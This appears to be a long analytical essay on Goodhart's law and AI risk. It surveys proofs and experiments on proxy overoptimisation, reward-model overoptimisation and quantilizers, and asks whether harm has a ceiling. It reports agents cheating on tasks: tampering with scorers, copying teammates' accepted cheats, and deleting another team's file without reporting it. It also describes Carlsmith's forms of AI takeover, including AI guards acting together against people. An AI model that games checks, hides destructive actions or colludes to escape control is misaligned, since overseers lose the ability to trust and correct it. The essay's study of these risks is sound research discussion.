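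The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. Human height has a light tail, so nobody is three times as tall as the average adult. Wealth has a heavy tail, with a few people many thousands of times richer than average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang first assume that the true score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a blind pick averages 0.5. If the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size, the average true score rises as selection tightens, then levels off. Any further rise in the measured score comes entirely from error. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, and it supports only the claim that gains stall. If both the true score and the error follow bell curves, the average true score keeps rising. The measure does become a poorer guide among the top scorers, but very slowly.

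The outcome is worse if the errors follow a power law, which has a heavy tail. As selection tightens, the average true score rises at first, then falls sharply back to 0.5. Under very tight selection, nearly every option that passes does so because of an enormous error, and such errors are as common among bad options as among good ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law because more optimisation does harm over part of the range. But the average falls only to the level of a random choice, so the harm is limited to losing the earlier gains.

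If the error in a measured score is independent of the true score, selecting the options that score above a threshold can waste all the effort of optimising, but it cannot cause net harm. An option with a better true score needs less luck to pass the threshold, so the options that pass cannot be worse on average than options in general.

Strong selection causes net harm only if the worst options also have the most misleading measurements. For example, an honest company's reported profits are roughly right, while a fraudulent company's may be far too high, so an investor who always buys the company with the highest reported profits will end up owning frauds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the true score has no lower limit and worse options have heavier-tailed errors. As selection tightens, the average true score of the selected options falls without limit, even though the error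 averages zero and has the same variance at every true score. This proves that harm can be unlimited, but the proof requires a goal with no lowest value.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which the true score cannot fall below zero and averages 1 before selection. Bad options again tend to have the largest errors. When selection admits only options that measure above a high threshold m, the average true score is roughly (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b is larger for lighter tails. With η = 1 and b = 3, a threshold of 10 cuts the average from 1 to about 0.01, and a threshold of 100 cuts it to about 0.0001. Selection therefore does net harm and removes nearly all of the average true score, but the loss stops at zero. With b = 4, a threshold of 10 gives about 0.001, so a lighter tail makes the loss faster in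 this example. The usual advice to worry about heavy tails is therefore incomplete, because the link between error and goal also matters.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also use "strong" in a stricter sense, for cases in which the goal falls to its minimum. They call the bell-curve case "benign". When "strong Goodhart" appears in an argument about AI, it helps to check whether it refers to a fall from a peak or a fall to the minimum.

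El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when a proxy's errors have heavy tails, even a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 with the true goal may be counterproductive for choosing anything more selective than the top 49%. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. They also simulate an algorithm that recommends content to a user, where the designers underestimate how habit-forming the content is. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the proxy scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, and true scores in the simulation could not fall below zero.

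*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) starts from the fact that nobody can inspect the tail of the error in a system meant to serve every human preference. It concludes that strong Goodhart effects are a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation, and that developers should limit optimisation on principle because they cannot tell in advance where the breaking point lies. The case for caution is reasonable, but ignorance about the tail is not evidence that it is heavy, and even a heavy tail does not by itself imply net harm.

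### When "catastrophic" means no improvement

Language models are a more practical setting. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also penalise the language model for straying too far from the base model they started with, to keep it from exploiting errors in the reward model. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the trained model often gives answers that the base model would hardly ever give.

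In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. Suppose a language model replaces only one answer in 10,000 with an answer that the reward model overrates by a million points. The average reward rises by 100 points, but the penalty stays small because, with a heavy tail, such overrated answers were not all that rare to begin with. By giving such answers less often but choosing ones that are even more overrated, the model can raise its average reward without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero.

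Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The name is misleading in a discussion of existential risk, because the trained model is only no more useful than the base model, and nobody is worse off for using it. The theorem therefore supports the claim that gains stall. If the errors have light tails and are independent of usefulness, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite, that relaxing the penalty can make the model as useful as one likes.

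Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 passages written by a language model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger reward model would overrate. A language model that used the best such text 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward while diverging by more than 13 units, a very small gain for that much divergence. They warn that later reward models may have heavier tails, and that errors in practice are probably not independent of usefulness. Capping the reward would prevent this particular failure.

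### Leaving something out of the proxy

Often the proxy is an accurate measure of part of the goal rather than a noisy measure of the whole goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose owner cares about several attributes of the world but has told it about only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The proxy doesn't include the omitted attributes, so the robot will give up any amount of them for the slightest gain in the others.

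Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. To represent users' finite attention, the model limits the sum of the squares of the four scores to 100.

Suppose the service starts with scores of 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being, which total 16 and use up the whole budget of 100. If the robot shifts resources until every score is 5, the total rises to 20, the best possible. But the proxy can still go up, so the robot continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, which is less than at the start, so the robot has done net harm even though the proxy contained no error.

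Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum in that state. Their second theorem shows that, under certain conditions, optimisation will eventually push utility down to any given level, however low, or below it, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, the conditions require that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. They hold, for example, when each further gain in an attribute matters less than the last while using at least as many resources.

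Each attribute in their model has a lower bound, so the harm is limited, although the theorem does not specify how low the bound is. The phrase "arbitrarily low overall utility" in their abstract is easy to misread as proof of unlimited harm. If diversity and well-being can't go below zero, the loss in the example stops at 14.1. Optimisation can't push the expected value of the true goal below the goal's minimum, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value it averages over. If the goal were the number of people alive, the loss would stop at extinction.

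They also consider two remedies. The first is to stop the robot from changing any attribute its instructions omit, which would be hard in practice. The second is for people to keep replacing the proxy with whatever they care about most at the time. They prove that the second remedy can produce steady improvement, as long as the robot does not waste resources or change the world faster than people can react.

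### Quantilizers: permitted harm and its limit

A system can also be designed to optimise less strongly. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base policy that people consider fairly safe, such as imitating what a human would do. It ranks the possible actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, giving each of these actions the same relative weight as the base policy does. At q = 1 it just follows the base policy, and as q shrinks towards zero it comes closer to a full maximiser.

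Choosing from the top fraction q of actions can make any given action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, so choosing from the top tenth can make it at most ten times as likely. The safety guarantee is that if every action has some hidden harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base policy, even if nobody knows what the hidden harms are. As the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains, Taylor also proved that, for a given limit on how much more likely any action may become, no other method gets a higher expected score on the proxy.

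MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a notice of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose a careful human trader has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing an action that crashes the market, at a cost of $100 billion, and that no other action does harm. Imitating the trader then has an expected cost of $100,000 per decision.

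| Fraction q from which the agent chooses | Limit on expected cost from the 1/q formula | Highest expected cost actually possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | $1 trillion | $100 billion |

The harm that the guarantee permits grows tenfold each time the agent becomes ten times more selective, until a crash could be certain. After that the formula's bound keeps growing, but the agent can do nothing worse than crash the market. The guarantee also depends on how safe the base policy is. A quantilizer that imitates a reckless trader may be ten or a thousand times as dangerous as the trader.

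In this example a crash costs $100 billion however hard the agent optimises, but stronger optimisation raises the permitted probability of a crash. So expected harm can rise steeply with optimisation even when the severity curve, which describes how bad a failure is once it happens, is flat.

### Two experiments from 2022

The theorems show what could happen under stated assumptions. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effects of optimisation on language models of the time. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They then trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against these proxies, and checked the results against the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

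They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. The alternative was reinforcement learning. They measured how far the model had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from where it started, and found that simple formulas fitted the change in gold score:

- for best-of-n sampling, R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d)

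Here α reflects how fast the gold score improves at first, and β reflects how fast that improvement fades. Both depend on the proxy, and larger proxy models were more robust to optimisation.

The formulas imply that a system can be well past the best stopping point and still be better than it was before optimisation. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, d = α/β. If the peak came at n = 100, the model would have to write about five million answers, and keep the one the proxy scored highest, before the gold score fell back to that level. For reinforcement learning, the gold score returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

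These curves fall without limit if extended far enough, but that is a property of the formulas, and the experiment gives no evidence for it. Gao and his colleagues advise caution about extrapolation. They think the pattern may break down once models can deliberately manipulate a proxy, which theirs were too weak to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the "true" goal in the experiment was a fixed model, so any conclusion about human preferences is an inference. Capability also mattered less than one might expect, since a language model five times as large gained less from the same optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

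Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found a closer link with capability in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, also from 2022. They trained agents on flawed rewards in four simulated settings and varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training time, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations. In one setting, an agent controlled some of the cars where a slip road joined a motorway. The aim was short journeys, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones blocked the slip road, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the slip road waited.

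Pan and his colleagues found that more capable agents often ended up with "higher proxy reward and lower true reward than less capable agents", a finding that *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes as a warning about legal and financial AI. In some settings the true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold, because the agents had found a different strategy. This is the best experimental evidence linking an agent's skill to the harm it does by optimising a bad proxy. It also suggests that stronger systems may fail with little warning, even after weaker ones have produced good results. But the experiments compared stronger and weaker agents under the same reward in the same simulated world, and the stronger agents had no way to do harm outside it.

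### How current models go wrong

More recent evidence does not show a simple rise. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether capable models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting incoherently. They split a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. If the right answer to a question is 10, a model that always answers 14 has only bias, while a model that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time has only variance, because its answers average 10. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is zero for the first model and one for the second.

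Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments. Goodhart's law is mainly a theory of bias, since it concerns a system that pushes consistently towards the wrong target. If long tasks tend to produce scattered errors, many failures of capable systems may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a proxy. Scattered errors can still do harm, and a model can become more incoherent in this sense even while its total error falls. The paper starts from the premise that failures grow more severe as people entrust models with larger tasks.

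Cheating is closer to what Goodhart had in mind. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test in more detail. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

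OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of its successor, Opus 5.5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated far less than the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. We would expect the opposite if cheating simply rose with capability. The margins of error are wide (for Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%), and models in the same family differ in size and purpose as well as age. Even so, the large differences between developers suggest that training matters a great deal.

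How often a model cheats can also depend on what it sees other agents do, even when its skill stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, in which agents could see what their teammates had submitted. When the shared record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

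### Pressure on a proxy and power in the world

In the theorems, the proxy and the available options stay fixed while the optimisation gets stronger. A system's power also includes its access and authority, and these can grow without any change in how hard it optimises. The program that exploited a bug to raise its video-game score, for example, optimised its proxy very hard but had no access to anything outside the game.

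In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimisation determines how close an attribute omitted from the proxy gets to its minimum. How low that minimum is depends partly on the system's access and authority. An optimiser running a recommendation service might reduce the diversity of what people watch to nothing. If engineers connected the same optimiser to a water system and again left something out of the proxy, it could do far more damage, such as emptying a reservoir, without being any more skilled. Goodhart's law therefore supports Getting Worse most strongly when people give a system more to control but keep a proxy that was only good enough for a smaller job.

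People can also improve the proxy as a system grows more powerful, as developers do when they train cheating out of a new model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. Responding in time is harder when systems act quickly. Knight Capital's trading software, for example, caused heavy losses in 45 minutes.

Expected harm from cheating can rise even as the rate of cheating falls. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and regards the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that even at a constant rate, the consequences could grow as models become more capable, because successful cheats could do more harm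 and be harder to detect. If developers cut the rate from 8% to 0.8%, expected harm would still rise if the average cheat did more than ten times as much damage. Gray Swan's rate does not measure this change in damage, because a run in which an agent deletes one file counts the same as one in which it wrecks a whole database.

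## Whether harm has a ceiling, and how much power it takes to reach it

A ceiling on harm is a level of severity that no failure can exceed, however powerful the system. Whether one exists depends on how we measure severity. Optimising a bad proxy can do no more harm once the true goal is at its lowest possible value, but when the true goal is everything people care about, it is hard to say what that value is, or whether there is one.

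### Counting deaths

If severity is the number of people a failure kills, the ceiling is the number of people alive, now a little over eight billion. This ceiling does not depend on the system, so a system that could kill everyone ten times over can do no more harm, on this measure, than one that could only just do it once.

This ceiling would be very hard to reach. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes how he and two colleagues tried to work out how an AI system could kill everyone. They asked only whether a system could succeed, not whether it would try. They concluded that some people would most likely survive even if it fired all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for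 the species to recover. Several diseases released together could probably be almost 100% lethal, but the system would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The other route the team found plausible was to make a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases that are much stronger than carbon dioxide, which could leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the intention to do so, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to win people's help and conceal its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed. None of their scenarios could happen by accident. They considered only known kinds of threat, so a system that invented a new weapon might have an easier task. Still, their work suggests that the last few deaths would take far more power than most of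 the earlier ones. Killing 100% of people rather than 99.99% would add less than a million deaths to a toll of eight billion, so the severity curve, measured in deaths, would be almost flat well before it reached the ceiling.

### Peace, a terrible war and a final one

The last deaths matter much more if severity includes the loss of humanity's future. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to say the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, so most of human history could still lie ahead after the first war but not after the second.

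Parfit was right about what most people think. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which researchers gave 1,251 members of the British public five variations on his question. One group compared no catastrophe with catastrophes that killed 80% and 100% of people. Most ranked extinction as the worst outcome, but less than a quarter said the difference between 80% and 100% was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80%.

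Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), gives a rough idea of the size of that step. If the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10^16 more lives. Killing the last 1% of today's population would add about 80 million deaths, but it would also prevent all of those future lives. If each of them counts as much as a life today, severity would rise steadily with the death toll up to 99%, then jump more than a millionfold at extinction.

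The jump is smaller if the survivors of the first war might never recover. If there is a 10% chance that they never do, the war that kills 99% already destroys a tenth of the future in expectation, and killing the remaining 1% as well destroys the other nine tenths. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, and thinks that anyone who predicts otherwise has to give a reason, such as the disaster permanently destroying a resource needed for recovery.

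Severity measured in this way also has a ceiling, although it is extremely high. Bostrom estimates that biological humans spread across the reachable universe could live at least 10^34 years in total, and that minds running on computers could live at least 10^54. The total is limited because even an advanced civilisation would have a finite supply of energy and could not expand faster than light. A failure that destroyed everything valuable that could have followed would reach this ceiling.

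Not everyone counts the future lives as a loss. Karnofsky argues both sides in Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*. For one side, he imagines a crowd of everyone who exists or ever could, more than 99.999% of whom are only potential people. Preventing 10,000 early deaths today would help far fewer of them than reducing the risk of extinction by one part in a hundred million, which would help about 100 million. Someone who thinks that a person who never exists has missed nothing would reject this comparison.

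Antinatalists go further and hold that it is wrong to create new people. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) explains that antinatalism makes extinction obligatory when the alternative is to have more children, even if those children would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. On that view, the lost future does not make a catastrophe more severe.

If only people who already exist count, the ceiling is again the most harm a failure can do to the present population. That may still be higher than a count of deaths suggests. Bostrom points out that advanced technology might let people live for an extremely long time, in which case somebody killed today could lose much more than a few decades.

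### Bad futures that people survive

An AI system could also destroy much of the future's value without killing everyone. Bostrom's 2013 paper refines the scales in his earlier chart of risks by scope and intensity, and renames intensity "severity". Scope now runs from one person to all future generations, and severity runs from imperceptible, such as the loss of a single hair, to crushing, which means death or a permanently ruined life. An existential catastrophe has to be crushing for all, or almost all, future generations. A short-lived global tyranny is crushing for the people who live under it, but it is not an existential catastrophe because later generations escape.

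Extinction is one way this could happen. Humanity might also survive but never develop advanced technology, or develop it and then use it so badly that most of the possible value never appears. Bostrom gives the example of a rich and capable civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience, so that arguably nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne rank outcomes from most to least severe: extinction, near-extinction, loss of autonomy and loss of control. They count all but the last as existential. Measuring severity by how much of the future is lost could change the order. If the population recovered after 5,000 years of near-extinction, the delay would be only 0.0005% of a billion years, and Bostrom calls a delay of even several million years "brief" in this context. A comfortable but permanent loss of control could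 be far worse by this measure if the AI systems in charge made poor use of everything beyond the Earth.

In a published comment on the paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that the scale leaves out welfare. AI systems might compete with people for resources and leave them with lives so poor that the result is as bad as extinction. She thinks this should also count as an existential threat.

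Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their definition leaves out lasting misery, and they treat the choice of definition as a question of usefulness. But they doubt that including such misery would change the total risk much. In their simple model, either people and AI systems live together peacefully, people control the AI systems, or the AI systems control people. They see little reason to expect lasting misery in the first two cases, although people might impoverish themselves by spending vast resources on keeping AI under control. In the third case, they think the AI systems would have to intend the misery. They see no obvious reason why a system that pushed people down to subsistence while competing for resources would stop there instead of taking what people needed to survive.

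One answer is that the system might care about people a little. Greenblatt thinks a slight motive might be enough to keep people alive, but that motive may not be enough to give them good lives. If he is right about how little it takes, lasting low welfare is more likely than the reply by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggests, and it could happen without any system intending it.

### Fates worse than extinction

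Bostrom's chart includes, in brackets, a level beyond existential catastrophe on each of its two scales. "Cosmic" scope would mean that the disaster also prevented intelligent life from arising anywhere else in the part of the universe it could affect. "Hellish" severity would mean a condition much worse than death. Bostrom does not explore either level, but he does say that one existential catastrophe could be good if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. Existential catastrophes can therefore differ in severity, and a system able to cause one might not be able to cause the worst.

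Cappelen and colleagues doubt that there is a maximum to the damage AI could do, and give the example of people being enslaved and tortured forever. They use the name "Arbitrary Danger" for the possibility that harm has no inherent limit as AI systems advance. They do not argue at length that this possibility is real, so the case against a ceiling has to rest on kinds of harm that could keep growing after everyone was dead or under an AI system's control.

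The clearest case is suffering. Martin's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, examines how people could use AI to cause outcomes at least as bad as extinction. In his "Hell on Earth" scenario, AI makes it extremely easy to radicalise people, and the ideologies that spread best are cruel, with some glorifying suffering. They permanently change what people value, and the suffering continues indefinitely. Martin also considers a future in which followers of one ideology use AI to take control of the world and prevent any later change. He rates this kind of totalitarianism as moderate to high in severity and low in plausibility, but says his ratings are only first impressions.

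Harm might also extend to beings other than people. Martin includes the continued suffering of animals and the suffering of conscious AI systems, but puts question marks for both severity and plausibility because so much depends on one's moral views. Bostrom notes that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans died out, though this would be less likely if the great apes were gone too. A system powerful enough to kill the apes as well would then do somewhat more harm than one that killed only people.

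More power could increase each of these harms. A system confined to Earth might torment billions of beings, and one able to settle other star systems could create and torment many more. If severity means the total amount of suffering, it could keep rising with power well beyond the level needed to cause human extinction.

Even then, harm could not grow without limit if Bostrom is right about physics. The finite supply of energy limits how many terrible lives the future could contain, just as it limits how many good ones, and no torture could last forever. But this ceiling may be so remote that it makes no practical difference. Only a system that controlled everything it could ever reach could cause that much harm, and any much weaker system could still do more harm if it gained power.

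The usual reply to such examples is that they are very unlikely. Killing or neglecting people takes much less control than keeping them alive in misery for centuries. Endless torture would require a stable system working towards a very particular result, so the argument Cappelen and colleagues make elsewhere, that damage doesn't require precise aim, does not apply here. Greenblatt thought even an active wish to kill people was relatively unlikely, and a wish to torture them seems even less likely.

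However, a low probability does not put a ceiling on harm. An outcome a thousand times as bad as extinction and a thousand times less likely adds just as much to expected harm. But it gives a reason to fear delay only if it becomes more likely, or worse, as systems become more powerful. A more powerful system could cause more suffering if it wanted to, but nobody has shown that it would be more likely to want to. A system could also cause suffering without wanting to, for example by running enormous numbers of conscious programs and taking no interest in how they felt. That may be the more serious possibility, since it requires no cruel aim and the amount of suffering would grow with the system's resources.

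### Bounded and unbounded utility

A different reply is that harm may grow without limit while its moral importance does not. People who use expected utility to compare risky choices assign each outcome a number, called its utility, which is higher for better outcomes. Utility is bounded below if there is some number that no outcome's utility can fall below, and unbounded below if there is no such number. If utility is bounded below, severity has a ceiling even if the number of victims could grow forever.

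Parfit shows how such a limit might work for good lives. Suppose the first life is worth 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Every extra life adds something, but the total never reaches 2. The total can still grow without limit when each life adds less than the one before, as it does if the values are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Parfit also considers a limit on how much the quantity of happiness in any one period can matter. A longer future could still be more valuable under that limit, because each new period would add value.

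Parfit thinks a limit is much harder to defend for suffering. He imagines one hell in which ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years, and another in which ten million people suffer equally great agony for one day less than fifty years. The second hell contains almost a million times as much suffering, and it seems absurd to call it better because each person suffers for a day less. Someone could call it better only by holding that further suffering hardly matters past a certain total, which Parfit finds very implausible. He holds that it is always bad if one more person has to endure extreme agony, and just as bad however many others are already enduring it.

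The main drawback of bounded utility is that additional victims eventually count for almost nothing. If each victim's agony counted half as much as the previous victim's, as the value of each life does in Parfit's series, the eleventh victim would count for about a thousandth as much as the first. A slower decline would postpone the problem to the billionth victim or later, but at some point a decision-maker would have almost no reason to save another billion people from torture.

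Unbounded utility has a different problem, which is that extremely small probabilities can outweigh everything else. Using only his smallest estimate of the future, 10^16 lives, Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. Unbounded utility can make this much worse, because a larger harm is always possible. In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no weapon demands a wallet and threatens to use magical powers to cause enormous harm. If the victim gives the threat one chance in a trillion, the stranger can threaten something a trillion times as bad. Bostrom acknowledges that infinite values and extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for such theories.

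Parfit also tried putting a limit on the value of happiness but none on the badness of suffering. This implies that a large enough population of people much happier than us would be worse than the present one, merely because each of their lives contained some intense suffering. He called this the Ridiculous Conclusion. He then tried counting extra suffering as bad only when it occurs in a life not worth living, but that led to another conclusion he found absurd. He never found a theory that avoided all these problems. Since every option has a serious flaw, it would be unwise to be certain either that severity has a moral ceiling or that it has none.

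### The terminal threshold

The terminal threshold is the lowest level of power at which a failure can reach the ceiling, leaving no chance to recover or try again. Beyond that level, more power doesn't make the worst possible outcome any worse. A system past the threshold may still never fail, or may fail only mildly. If utility only approaches a limit, as in Parfit's series, no failure reaches the ceiling, so the threshold has to mean the lowest level of power at which a failure could come so close that the difference no longer matters.

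People who worry about AI often describe something similar when they say humanity must succeed on the "first critical try". In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith ties the phrase to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to. No takeover attempt could succeed before an AI system has this advantage, but afterwards people's safety depends on what the system chooses to do. The first critical try comes when a system first has the advantage. Others may follow, since people could then build a stronger system that has it too.

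Carlsmith separates four forms of the advantage according to how many AI systems it would take and how closely they would have to act together:

| Form | What would be enough for AI systems to take over | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system tries, without help from any other | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single system |
| Coordination | A group of systems agree to try together | Stop them from communicating, and rely less on AI systems to restrain one another |
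| Short-term correlation | Many systems seek power within a short time, without any agreement | Very hard, because blocking communication is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many systems seek power over a long time, without any agreement | Notice and correct each case before the next one |

Carlsmith thinks people could prevent any single AI system from gaining a unilateral advantage, and should try to. But if they use other powerful AI systems as guards, the guards and the system they are guarding may together be able to take over. They might have no way to coordinate, but they could still act at the same time without a plan. A war or natural disaster might give many of them the same opportunity, or one might rebel and others join it in the hope of sharing the gains.

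The terminal threshold therefore depends partly on the world around the AI systems. Better computer security or more independent human institutions could raise it, and growing reliance on AI could lower it. A system above the threshold in one decade might be below it in another, even with the same skills.

Carlsmith also doubts that there must be a sharp line. One system might have a 1% chance of succeeding if it tried to take over, its successor 5% and the next 30%. None of them would be the first to have a decisive advantage in any clear sense. Even if there were a definite moment, he adds, people might not know they had reached it.

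Some of Carlsmith's readers questioned whether the idea is useful. One thought people could lose meaningful control before any AI system gained this kind of advantage, because growing AI capability might favour arrangements in which people have less control. Another complained that if AI does kill everyone, there must have been some moment when this became inevitable, so saying so adds no information. He gave the example of someone told decades ago that everyone would one day rely on an AI in their phone for directions. That person might have concluded that the AI could take over the world, but nobody worries that phone assistants will conspire to send people the wrong way. The reader thought only careful study of existing systems could improve on such guesses.

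That complaint has some merit, because an estimate of the threshold for real systems means little unless it specifies which measure of severity it uses, whether it covers one system or many, how long those systems would have to act, what defences people would have, and what chance of success counts as high enough. With those details settled, people could study the threshold, for example by testing whether a system can copy itself to other computers or persuade people to conceal what it is doing. Carlsmith expects the case for the safety of near-term AI systems to rest heavily on claims about what they cannot do, even if they try. Relying on such a claim to avoid disaster is itself a critical try, because the claim might be wrong.

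### Where each measure puts the ceiling

The measures of severity put the ceiling at very different heights, and a failure would need different amounts of power to reach them.

| Measure of severity | Where the ceiling is | What a failure would have to do to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among people now alive | The world's population, about eight billion | Kill everyone, including people in isolated communities |
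| Lost future | Everything valuable that could have followed, at least 10^16 lives on Bostrom's smallest estimate | Cause extinction, or permanently put the future to worthless use |
| Suffering, with every victim counting equally | No ceiling in principle, and in practice only the limit that physics sets | Fill all the resources that a system could ever reach with suffering |
| Any of these harms, with bounded utility | A fixed limit, which depends on the moral theory | Do so much harm that any more would hardly count |

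The ceiling for the lost future is far higher than the ceiling for deaths, but it might take less power to reach. A system that permanently took control and wasted the future would not have to find the last isolated communities, and might not have to kill anyone. But someone who gives most weight to suffering should put the terminal threshold far beyond the power needed for extinction or a takeover. For that person, delay could still make a failure much worse if the system went from being able to kill everyone to being able to spread suffering across many stars.

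## How a ceiling on harm changes the calculation of expected harm

A ceiling on harm limits how much worse a delay can make a failure. To see how far this weakens the anti-safety argument, suppose a failure is certain, so a safety measure can only change how powerful the system is when it fails. Whether the measure does harm then depends on the severity curve, which gives the expected severity of a failure at each level of power.

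### Four severity curves

Cappelen and colleagues give this curve more than one shape. In one place they suppose that damage grows in proportion to the time before failure, and elsewhere that it grows steeply or exponentially. Their example of a climber suggests a curve that rises until the height where a fall would kill her, then stays flat. The table gives invented figures for four shapes, chosen so that a failure at power 10 does 100 units of harm in each.

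| Shape of the curve | Harm done by a failure | Power 2 | Power 5 | Power 10 | Power 15 | Power 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10 × power | 20 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Ever steeper | Power squared | 4 | 25 | 100 | 225 | 900 |
| Levelling off | 10 × power, up to a ceiling of 100 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sudden step | 10 below power 10, and 100 from there up | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

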